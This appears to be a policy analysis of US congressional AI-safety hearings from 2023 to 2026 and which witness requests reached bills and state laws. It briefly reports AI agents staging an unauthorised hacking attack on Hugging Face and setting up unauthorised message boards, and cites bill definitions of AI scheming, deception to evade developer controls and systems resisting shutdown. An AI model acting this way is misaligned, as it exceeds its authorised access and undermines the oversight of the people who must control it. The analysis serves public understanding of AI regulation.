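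University researchers have interests as well. Bengio told Klobuchar that academics are a good yardstick for judging technology companies because many have no commercial ties and need to protect their reputations, though he admitted they were "not perfect". He then asked for safety research to receive at least as much money as work on making AI more capable. Russell, who had spent most of the previous decade studying how to control AI, favoured a recall rule that would push companies to pay for such research. Mitchell wanted federal grants for her proposed science of training data. People who study a problem often know best what research is missing, but Congress should not treat them as neutral judges of how much money their field needs.

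### Safety researchers, ethics researchers and sceptics

The choice of witnesses also affected what Congress heard. Researchers in AI ethics mostly study harms that are already happening, such as bias, deepfakes and invasions of privacy. *Some cheerful notes on the US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI* (Häggström, 2024) describes years of tension between ethics and safety researchers, with people in each field accusing the other of wasting time and resources on the wrong problems. This dispute matters at a hearing because a panel has only a few seats.

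All the witnesses in July 2023 warned of severe risks, but senators mostly asked about other subjects, so the witnesses had to answer questions outside their expertise. When Blackburn asked how musicians could make a living if AI imitated them, Russell replied that he was "not really an expert on copyright at all" and recommended that the committee invite the legal scholar Pam Samuelson. When Hawley asked about banning Chinese components, Amodei said he did not know much about the issue. An ethics researcher or a lawyer could have given more useful answers on copyright and privacy.

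Blumenthal's panel in September 2024 was more balanced. Häggström places Toner and Saunders on the safety side and Mitchell and Harris closer to ethics. He was pleased that they did not attack one another's priorities. All four opposed relying on companies to regulate themselves and broadly agreed on outside checks and whistleblower protections. Toner said her proposals would also help with many current harms, and Saunders told senators that the witnesses could find common ground despite their different concerns.

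This agreement weakens but does not remove the complaint that safety witnesses crowd out everyone else. Independent auditors can look for both racial bias and an ability to help with weapons, but with limited time they have to decide what to check first. In their written statements, neither Toner nor Saunders asked for the labels on synthetic media that Harris wanted. If Congress had heard only from them, it might have written a law that left out deepfakes.

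Most House hearings on AI in 2025 left out safety researchers, but at a hearing in September 2026, three of the five witnesses came from organisations that study dangerous AI behaviour.

The July 2023 panel included no sceptics of the warnings. Amodei noted in his written testimony that he, Bengio and Russell had all signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Bengio wrote that recent progress had led him, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, to revise their estimates of when AI would reach human level. LeCun, a well-known critic of warnings that AI might wipe out humanity, was not there to explain his disagreement. Mitchell came closer to offering a sceptical view in 2024, when she argued that extreme behaviour was likely mainly if the training data contained something similar.

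A sceptic on the July 2023 panel might have asked Amodei how well people in Anthropic's biology study did with only a search engine, the comparison that Hong and colleagues later made in their trial. The sceptic might also have joined Bengio in correcting Blumenthal's summary of when the witnesses expected superhuman AI. Toner told senators in 2024 that "experts disagree wildly on what to expect in the future", but the 2023 panel had shown them only a narrow part of that disagreement.

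## Which requests became bills or laws?

Members of Congress wrote most of the witnesses' main requests into bills, but by early December 2026 Congress had passed none that would regulate frontier models. Export controls on chips were closest to passing, because members were negotiating to attach them to the annual defence bill. State legislatures acted before Congress on safety plans, incident reports and outside audits.

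The table pairs each request with the closest provision in a federal bill. A month in the last column shows when the bill's status was last recorded.

| Request | Who made it, and when | Closest provision | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences or prior approval | Altman, May 2023; Russell and Bengio, July 2023; Harris, September 2024 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538): federal approval before release | In committee in both chambers (November) |
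| Compulsory testing | Amodei, July 2023 | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938): classified government tests | In committee; sponsors sought a vote (September) |
| Independent evaluation | Bengio, July 2023; Toner and Saunders, September 2024; Hobbhahn, September 2026 | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925): yearly audits, and licensed evaluators for the largest developers | In committee (September) |
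| Transparency and incident reports | Toner, September 2024; Painter and Kokotajlo, September 2026 | FRONTIER Act: published safety plans and reports of serious incidents | In committee (September) |
| Whistleblower protection | Toner and Saunders, September 2024 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792, H.R. 3460) | Senate bill in committee (July) |
| Liability | Toner and Harris, September 2024; Ohm, September 2026 | AI Agent Accountability Act and CLAIM Act: lawsuits over hacking by agents | Proposed, not law (November) |
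| A reliable way to shut systems down | Russell, July 2023 | AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed, not law (November) |
| Slower development | Kokotajlo, September 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: a pause until new rules exist | In committee in both chambers (November) |
| Chip export controls | Amodei, July 2023; Clark, Beall and Graham, 2025 | Three export bills | Under negotiation for the defence bill |
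| A permanent legal basis for CAISI | Clark and Graham, 2025 | Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act | Included in a House draft (June) |

### From licences to compulsory tests

In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline called the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act. Under it, developers of advanced general-purpose models would have needed a licence from an independent oversight body. To keep the licence, they would have had to test models before release and report harmful incidents. The outline also included a right to sue.

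Six weeks earlier, Russell had asked for licences and an agency, and Amodei had asked for compulsory tests. But Altman had already proposed a licensing agency in May, and the two senators had introduced their bill on lawsuits before the July hearing. A year later, the senators still had no full bill.

Their next major proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, was narrower. They introduced it in the U.S. Congress on 29 September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Those that refused could not release their systems and would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

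The bill doesn't set a standard that models must meet in testing, so a developer that cooperated could release a model even if the tests went badly. Amodei had wanted failing models kept off the market. The energy secretary would have 360 days after enactment to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including any licensing requirements. The department would also draw up options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

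Beall's June 2025 request for a classified programme matches the bill more closely than Amodei's request does. Three months later, the bill proposed classified tests for both risks Beall had named, loss of control and use as a weapon, but its text mentions neither him nor any hearing.

Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026. In a letter quoted by Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, they argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess.

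The bills from Sanders and Casar come much closer to the licensing that witnesses proposed in 2023. Developers would submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before building an advanced system and would need its approval before releasing one, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The House bill's threshold is generally 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's, according to Hong Kong's The Standard.

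It would also pause development, with no fixed end date, until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. During the pause, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune the systems covered, or release any that were not already public. Read literally, the ban on modifying systems might stop a developer from retraining a released model to correct a dangerous fault.

Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the proposal in written statements. One was Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The White House opposed this approach. The Standard reports that one of Trump's executive orders rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models.

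### Outside evaluators and incident reports

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes duties that increase with a developer's size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Developers with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would also have to publish a safety plan, follow it and pay for a yearly independent audit. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and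 AI spending of at least $10 billion, would have to hire a licensed evaluator to assess them continuously.

The bill would create a federal authority to license auditors, which Toner had asked for in 2024. Altman, Russell and Bengio had instead wanted developers to need a licence.

Under the bill, evaluators could see unredacted records at any time, which comes close to the employee-level access that Hobbhahn wanted. The bill also addresses a weakness in voluntary inspections by requiring evaluators who find an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, whether or not the developer agrees.

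The secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding of danger. If the developer challenged an order, the secretary would have to justify it. Russell had wanted companies to bear the burden of proof instead.

Whether the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cover an event like the Hugging Face attack would depend on its definition of an incident. The definition includes loss of control of a model but does not say what that means. It also includes deception that helps a model get around its developer's controls, except in a test designed to provoke deception. That exception would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in July, not trying to provoke deception.

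However, deception counts only if it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which the bill defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI might have argued that its agents' unauthorised message boards in May did not meet this standard. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario, by contrast, is too broad. It covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, so it could include a chatbot that writes 300 words when a user asked for 200.

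### The whistleblower bill, clause by clause

Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and five other senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025, eight months after Toner and Saunders testified. At least three of the six (Hawley, Blackburn and Amy Klobuchar) had questioned witnesses at their hearing.

The table sets the bill's clauses beside the two witnesses' requests and those in the open letter that Saunders attached to his statement.

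| Request | Clause in the bill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Protect reports of dangers that break no law (Toner, Saunders) | Covers failure to respond to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security | Matches, with a demanding test |
| Give employees a clear contact in government (Saunders) | Protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, the attorney general and Congress, but creates no new office | Partly matches |
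| Stop agreements from silencing critics (letter) | No contract can remove the rights in the bill | Matches only for the reports the bill protects |
| Stop companies from using equity as a punishment (letter) | Bans discrimination in employment and "post-employment" terms, without mentioning equity | Unclear |
| Provide an anonymous route to the board, regulators and outside experts (letter) | None | Absent |
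| Protect people who go public after other channels fail (letter) | None | Absent |

The bill also protects anyone, including former employees and contractors, who reports a security weakness that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system. It would cover an employee who reported weaknesses like those Saunders described at OpenAI.

The bill partly addresses Mitchell's objection that a company could disguise its reason for a dismissal. It uses the rules of proof from a law for airline workers, which require an employee to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer then has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

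The engineer who wanted six weeks to test a model's answers about dangerous viruses would be better protected under this bill. She could take her evidence to a regulator or a member of Congress, and the bill would protect her even if she was wrong, as long as her belief was reasonable. She would have difficulty showing a "specific" danger before she had run the tests. The bill would not protect her if she went to a journalist.

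If the company dismissed her, she would complain to the Labor Department, and could go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. After a year out of a job that paid $300,000, she could win her job back, $600,000 in back pay plus interest, and other damages, but none of this would delay the model's release.

The bill cites no testimony and has no findings section, where sponsors often explain why a law is needed. Grassley wrote to Altman about OpenAI's confidentiality agreements in August 2024, before the Senate hearing, so his interest predates it. Much of the bill's design is even older. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that Congress has repeatedly passed similar laws for particular industries, including one for nuclear energy workers in 1978.

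The Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's record of the bill. In June 2026, a larger House draft included whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan developed the FRONTIER Act from that draft, but Trahan's summary of the act lists no whistleblower section.

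### Lawsuits, shutdowns and slower development

Crowell & Moring describes two bills that would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents: the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy, and Trahan's CLAIM Act. Both resemble Ohm's proposal to let people sue an agent's developer or user. But Hawley was already planning liability legislation when Ohm testified.

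The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, resembles Russell's 2023 request for a reliable way to shut systems down. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow, suspend or stop them, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to do so. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed the July break-in, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Requiring a shutdown capability would not solve the problem Bengio raised of systems that resist shutdown.

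Kokotajlo's proposed limit on research computing does not appear in the published summaries of the FRONTIER Act or the Sanders-Casar bill. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would slow companies more abruptly than his limit, but Sanders and Casar introduced their bills a week before he testified.

Anthropic, Amodei's company, circulated its own draft bill in October 2026, but only as a proposal to lawmakers. The draft would require developers of the most powerful models to test them, publish the findings, accept independent evaluation and maintain strong security. It would also let the government block dangerous releases, the main feature of Amodei's 2023 plan that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill lacks. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER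 Act.

On 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to require risk assessments and outside evaluators inside AI companies, and to let the government halt development of a model too powerful to contain easily. He also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

The effect of the wait would depend on how quickly companies build models. If each model takes six months to build and the developer would otherwise immediately use it to help build the next, a 60-day wait lengthens the cycle to about eight months and a 90-day wait to about nine, slowing progress by a quarter to a third. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep using an older model during the wait.

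Amodei also backed three bills on exports. They would tighten the tracking of Nvidia's AI chips abroad, further restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. OpenAI supported the bills too.

### Attempts to override state laws

Several of these proposals would also preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject. In May 2025, before most of the safety bills existed, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment from Blackburn that removed the ban. Supporters of the ban then failed to attach a similar measure to that year's defence bill. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself.

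Obernolte and Trahan tried again in June 2026 with the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft. Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call that the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. They narrowed the provision after heavy criticism. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the FRONTIER Act, explains that the new clause applies to three functions instead of everything states might require of developers.

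That clause would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, independent auditing or incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at statutes such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. But because it refers to "new" obligations, it might leave duties already in force untouched. A court may have to decide how much of the existing laws would survive.

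Obernolte argues for preemption because a single national standard would spare developers from following different rules in different states. The FRONTIER Act would also give the federal government an emergency power that no state could exercise nationwide. But if a Commerce Secretary enforced the law weakly, states could not compensate with stronger audit or reporting rules.

*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that many Democrats considered the preemption clause unacceptable. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs said they disliked the bill because of preemption. Senator Maria Cantwell left preemption out of her own proposal for overseeing frontier models. Adam Thierer, a supporter of preemption, replied that no national compromise would be possible without it.

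Anthropic's October draft would also override some state laws. In June the company had said that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". Yeni Şafak calls the two positions contradictory, but that depends on whether the draft counts as a strong law. Bullock's comparison with the FRONTIER Act gives some reason to doubt that it does.

By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted any of these preemption proposals.

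### What the states did first

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, the same day that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill. The law requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents to the state. It also protects employees who work on severe risks and requires developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. The letter attached to Saunders's testimony had asked for such a channel. The federal whistleblower bill does not include one, but it would protect people in any job.

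New York's RAISE Act also requires safety plans and incident reports, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring independent audits, which IAPP's *A view from DC* identifies as the main difference between it and the California and New York laws. These measures are close to the transparency and auditing that Toner requested in 2024. California and New York did not adopt the licences that Russell and Bengio wanted.

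Several Senate witnesses had already taken part in California's debate. In August 2024, Bengio and Russell signed a letter supporting SB 1047, a stricter bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced before SB 53. Saunders and Kokotajlo criticised OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 in a letter, and Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 twelve days after the Senate's insiders hearing. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the following year. Harris's California bills dealt with election deepfakes instead.

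It is less clear whether these witnesses influenced the laws in New York and Illinois. Kokotajlo appeared before the New York City Council in October 2026, too late to affect the RAISE Act.

### Where the wording came from

Provisions that resemble testimony may have come from other sources, as the FRONTIER Act shows. Its definition of catastrophic risk follows California's SB 53 almost word for word, including the figures of 50 people and $1 billion and the list of crimes an unsupervised model might commit. According to IAPP, the audits in the June draft built on the Illinois law. Toner had asked for audits in 2024, but Obernolte and Trahan had more recent state laws to copy.

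A researcher's idea can also reach a bill before the researcher testifies. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines scheming as deception that includes an AI system "hiding its true capabilities and objectives". Apollo Research's December 2024 paper, *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, uses nearly the same words. Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, testified a year after the senators introduced their bill. The senators' staff might have read the paper, spoken to researchers or seen the Apollo report that Perry had put in the House record.

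Bills also borrow language from one another. The Hawley-Blumenthal definition of superintelligence includes AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across" most domains. The same phrase appeared a year later in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar. The whistleblower bill and the congressional draft *The Great American AI Act* (2026) share most of a definition of artificial intelligence, which comes from a defence law that Congress passed in 2018, five years before Altman's first hearing.

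Companies can also make proposals outside hearings. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation on 2 June 2026, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders and the Great American AI Act appeared. The timing does not prove that OpenAI influenced the draft, but lawmakers could have found ideas in the blueprint that also appear in testimony.

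Sponsors sometimes explain their reasons, though not always precisely enough to identify a source. The findings in Sanders's 2026 bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, begin with warnings from "leading experts and industry leaders", which could describe several hearing witnesses but also many other people. When he announced the proposed superintelligence ban, he cited recent incidents and the companies' promises to stop if their systems became unsafe, according to his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. A draft that changed after a hearing, or correspondence in which staff asked a witness for wording, would be much stronger evidence that testimony had shaped a bill.

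## Did testimony change what Congress worked on?

Testimony probably had only a small effect on what Congress worked on between 2023 and 2026. It may have helped a few members who already cared about AI risk to develop proposals. The biggest burst of activity, in September 2026, followed an attack by AI agents and public warnings from people inside AI companies. It was well under way before the Senate hearing on September 30.

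### Two explanations and how to test them

Witnesses may have moved the legislative agenda (the bills, markups, votes and investigations on which Congress spends its time), or they may only have built a public record that became useful later because of events outside Congress. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2021) treat hearings as a sign of which issues have Congress's attention. A hearing therefore can't count as evidence that it changed the agenda, so the tests below look for steps beyond the hearing.

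| Test | If testimony moved the agenda | If testimony only built a record |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | New steps come soon after hearings | New steps come after accidents, scandals or elections |
| Sponsors | Members who heard the witnesses act more often than similar members who did not | Members act whether or not they heard the witnesses |
| Citations | Members give testimony as their reason | Members give incidents, press reports or company statements as their reason |
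| Wording | Bills contain ideas that first appeared in testimony | Bills copy older laws, state laws or published research |

Timing is the easiest of these to misread. About 38% of the days between 16 May 2023 and 1 December 2026 fell within 90 days after one of the seven main hearings, so a bill introduced on a random day in that period would have had about a 38% chance of seeming to follow a hearing.

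The dates of seven proposals can be roughly compared with those of the main hearings: the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, the whistleblower bill, the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill, the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act, the superintelligence ban and the Stop Rogue AI Act (a September 2026 proposal for federal guidelines on AI agents). Three of the seven came within 90 days of a main hearing, about as many as chance would produce. A 100-day limit would add two more, so the result depends heavily on the cut-off.

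Both explanations can be partly true. A member might hear a warning, do nothing for two years and then act on it after an accident. The best evidence for this would be that members who had heard the witnesses responded to the accident differently from similar members who had not.

### What research on hearings can show

Political scientists have studied large numbers of hearings, mostly to learn whom committees invite and how members behave. In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You (2022) collected data on 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018, and sorted the witnesses into 18 types by employer. They compared House hearings on a specific bill with hearings without one, allowing for differences between committees, subjects and Congresses.

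Hearings without a bill had larger shares of witnesses from universities, think tanks, corporations and government agencies, while hearings on a bill had larger shares from labour unions, trade associations and membership groups. Ban and colleagues conclude that committees look for analysis while they are working out a policy, and later turn to groups that can tell them about the likely political reaction to a bill.

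The Senate's AI panels resemble the earlier stage, because the titles of the four main hearings name no bill and most witnesses came from universities, research groups or companies. A witness probably has the best chance of shaping a proposal at that stage. But the study measures whom committees invited, not what happened to policy afterwards.

It also suggests why Congress depends on outsiders for advice about AI. In 1995, a new Republican majority in the House closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on new technologies. The two House committees that had used the office most then invited at least 24% fewer research witnesses relative to the trend at other committees. Ban and colleagues had expected this because the office's staff had helped committees navigate scientific research. With less of this help, a committee may rely more on the few experts its chair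 already knows.

Members also use hearings to address voters. Park (2021), in *When Do Politicians Grandstand?*, studied more than a million statements members made at 12,820 House hearings between 1997 and 2016. Online workers read pairs of statements and chose the one that expressed opinions more strongly and sought facts less. Park used their choices to train a model that scored all the statements from 0 to 100.

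Under divided government, the same member scored about 0.6 points higher when in the minority party than when in the majority. The gap was about 1.3 points when one party held both the House and the presidency. Both differences are modest compared with the standard deviation of a member's score over time, which was 4.3 points. Park argues that members with little power to pass laws make speeches instead.

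Voters seem to reward grandstanding. In Roll Call's *Why is Congress grandstanding* (2021), Park reports that members who grandstanded more than they had in the previous Congress tended to gain vote share. Angry questions at an AI hearing are therefore weak evidence that a senator plans to legislate. They could still affect the agenda indirectly, since such speeches can, according to Park, spread a way of seeing an issue to people outside Congress.

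Lewallen, Park and Theriault found more grandstanding at hearings about problems than at hearings about solutions or their implementation (*Grandstanding in Congressional hearings is not just about winning elections*, 2024). Lewallen, Theriault and Jones classified hearings by the kind of information they covered and found that members were receiving one-sided information (*Congressional dysfunction*, 2016). The July 2023 panel was one-sided in a different way, because all three witnesses had publicly warned of extinction. That might have made senators more likely to act, but it gave them less help in judging whether action was warranted.

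These findings apply only partly to the AI hearings. None of the data go past 2018. Park's study and the main comparisons by Ban and colleagues cover the House, while the hearings with the most testimony about severe risks were in the Senate. Congress also has more expertise available on some subjects than on others, as LegBranch's *Evaluating Congress's information processing capacity* points out. Most importantly, an average over thousands of hearings can't show the effect of a single hearing. Finding that requires looking at what followed each one.

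### After July 2023

The agenda explanation fits this period best. Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework about six weeks after Russell, Bengio and Amodei testified. Both senators had attended the hearing, and the framework included the licences and compulsory tests the witnesses had requested. No accident comparable to the Hugging Face attack happened in those six weeks.

But the two senators had also helped bring about the hearing, so their existing interest in AI could explain both the hearing and the framework. Altman had already proposed licences in May, and ChatGPT had made AI a major political subject. Separating the effect of the testimony from these causes would require a draft of the framework from before 25 July that was changed afterwards.

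Senator Chuck Schumer had chosen to hold closed briefings, the nine AI Insight Forums, before the July witnesses spoke. Hickok and Rotenberg wrote to him in June 2023 to object to his plan for private meetings. Altman's appearance in May might have encouraged that choice.

Congress took some formal steps on AI before its term ended in January 2025. A committee approved a bill on AI innovation and accountability from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), and Klobuchar's own committee advanced three bills on AI in elections. A bipartisan House task force published a report in 2024. NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) says that party leaders greeted this and later efforts "with a shrug". But the licensing plan closest to the July testimony had still not become a full bill a year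 later.

### After September 2024

Senators who spoke at the insiders' hearing were much more likely than other senators to be original sponsors of the whistleblower bill. At least three of the seven who spoke (43%) were among the bill's six original sponsors, compared with at most three of the other 93 senators (3%). But the seven had chosen to attend a hearing about AI insiders, so they were probably already more interested in the subject.

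The other tests favour the record explanation. Chuck Grassley, the bill's lead sponsor, had taken up the issue before the hearing and did not speak at it. The bill came eight months after the hearing, cites no testimony and follows older laws for other industries. The hearing may have helped recruit sponsors, but Grassley could have introduced much the same bill without it.

The November 2024 election also clearly changed the agenda. Once Republicans controlled both chambers, most AI hearings were about China, industry and cyberattacks. Some members were still concerned about loss of control, and Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill in September 2025, but congressional leaders gave the issue little time.

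By April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders was complaining that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the threat AI posed to humanity, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). That is an exaggeration, because a subcommittee had discussed the threat in 2023 and 2024. It is more accurate about the Senate as a whole, since most senators had attended none of the main hearings.

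### Autumn 2026

Members then produced proposals much faster. The main events were as follows.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face attack; members introduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 3 September | Sanders and Casar announce their plan to ban superintelligence |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic and accuses AI companies of "gambling with our lives" |
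| 9 September | Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announce the Stop Rogue AI Act; Hawley opens his investigation of OpenAI |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for companies to slow down |
| 15 September | Hawley and Blumenthal press for a vote on their testing bill |
| 30 September | The Senate subcommittee hears from Painter, Hobbhahn, Kokotajlo, Ohm and Gaudette |
| 3 November | Democrats win both chambers |

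By 11 September, dozens of lawmakers from both parties were promoting new proposals after years of limited action, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026). The hearing on the 30th came too late to have caused this surge. More likely, both had the same causes, since Hawley called the hearing to examine the July attack.

The agent incidents best explain the earliest activity. Gottheimer and Lawler cited the Hugging Face attack as an example of what their bill should prevent, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act appeared days after OpenAI's disclosure. But the FRONTIER Act developed from a June draft that predated the attack, so some of this work had started for other reasons.

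Coxon's resignation came next. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, links the mood on Capitol Hill to that week's warnings from Anthropic insiders. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* says Coxon set off the alarm. But his resignation can't account for the superintelligence ban, which Sanders and Casar had announced five days earlier.

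Company leaders' calls for a slowdown came after most of these proposals, but they changed what party leaders talked about and gave members reasons both for and against legislation. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said Congress should act in line with "some of the leading AI voices in the country". Speaker Mike Johnson replied that companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to. President Trump found the calls suspicious and asked when business leaders had ever requested rules that might bankrupt them.

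**Public opinion** changed too gradually to explain a surge in a single week. Hickok and Rotenberg cite Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. Voters' growing concern probably made members more willing to respond to an incident.

The midterm results came too late to cause the September proposals, though members may have expected AI to matter in their campaigns. In an NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined the two issues, and 76% of voters opposed a new data centre in their community, so some of the 56% may have been thinking about local construction rather than AI escaping human control.

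The approaching election may have delayed legislation. In September, NEPM reported that Democrats seemed ready to wait because they expected to control at least one chamber in January. The result lets them choose what committees do in 2027. According to Lau and colleagues, Jeffries had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions.

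The surge also produced more announcements than formal action. On 15 September, Roll Call reported that no AI safety bill had a critical mass of support. John Barrasso, the Senate Republican whip, saw no proposal that was going to get a vote. Several senators said their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its lunch that day. The House was about to leave until after the election, so the lack of votes in October is weak evidence about whether the witnesses on 30 September were persuasive.

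Two later actions by Representative Nathaniel Moran are better signs that testimony had some influence. At the June 2025 hearing, Moran asked Beall for a red line. Thirteen months later he co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, and in November 2026 he became a co-chair of a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation, which has more than two dozen members. Beall may have strengthened Moran's interest, but Moran's question suggests that he already had some, and the bill came after the attack was disclosed.

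The other sign is a change to the FRONTIER Act. In November, Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the bill to expand incident reporting and to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models, according to Lau and colleagues, who cite reporting by Politico. Painter had asked senators on 30 September for more public reporting of incidents, and Kokotajlo had warned them about automated AI research. But Trahan sits in the House, and by then people in the industry and the press were raising the same concerns.

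In late November, members gave reasons other than testimony for acting. *Democrats sound alarm on AI, call for action after Axios reporting* (Mills, 2026) describes four senators who demanded immediate limits after more than two dozen sources told Axios about fears inside OpenAI and Anthropic. One of them, Mark Kelly, wanted "independent examiners in these companies, now". Hobbhahn had asked the Senate for much the same thing eight weeks earlier, but Kelly mentioned people inside AI companies, not the hearing. Leaders of both companies had also endorsed independent assessment by then.

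Export controls on chips followed a similar pattern. Amodei asked for them in 2023, as did Clark, Beall and Graham in 2025. The effort to put them in the 2026 defence bill gained momentum in November after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive. The witnesses had put arguments for the controls on the record, but the scandal seems to have made the issue urgent.

Comparing September 2024 with September 2026 is perhaps the most useful test. In 2024, Saunders told senators under oath that OpenAI would not be ready for AGI and that its security had been weak. In 2026, Coxon made a broader accusation on social media, and members reacted within days. Both drew on experience inside the companies, so an insider's account was not enough by itself to prompt a reaction from Congress. By September 2026, there had also been an attack, other insiders were agreeing in public, and an election was eight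 weeks away.

### Public hearings and private briefings

Hickok and Rotenberg argue that Schumer's closed forums were a mistake. Technology executives got extraordinary access to senators, while the press and public could not hear or check what they said. The forums led to a report that mostly recommended new funding and included little about safeguards. Bills on election deepfakes, high-risk AI and personal data then failed despite support from both parties. Hickok and Rotenberg believe the closed meetings contributed to the bills' failure because the public did not understand the proposals or why they were needed.

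Hickok and Rotenberg also point out that the 9/11 Commission held public hearings even though it dealt with national security. They want the new Senate to hold hearings early in 2027 and to invite workers, teachers, parents and people affected by AI systems, as well as scientists. Both have some stake in the matter because they have testified themselves, Hickok in March 2023 and Rotenberg dozens of times.

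Their argument about transparency is stronger than their argument about results. Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning negotiations, and the Judiciary subcommittee's open hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 did not lead to a law either. The comparison therefore can't show that public forums would have led the bills to pass.

Closed meetings also have advantages. Amodei offered to brief senators privately on the details of Anthropic's biological weapons study. In September 2026, Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators on tests of frontier models, China's access to chips and cyberattacks using AI, none of which a public witness could have discussed fully.

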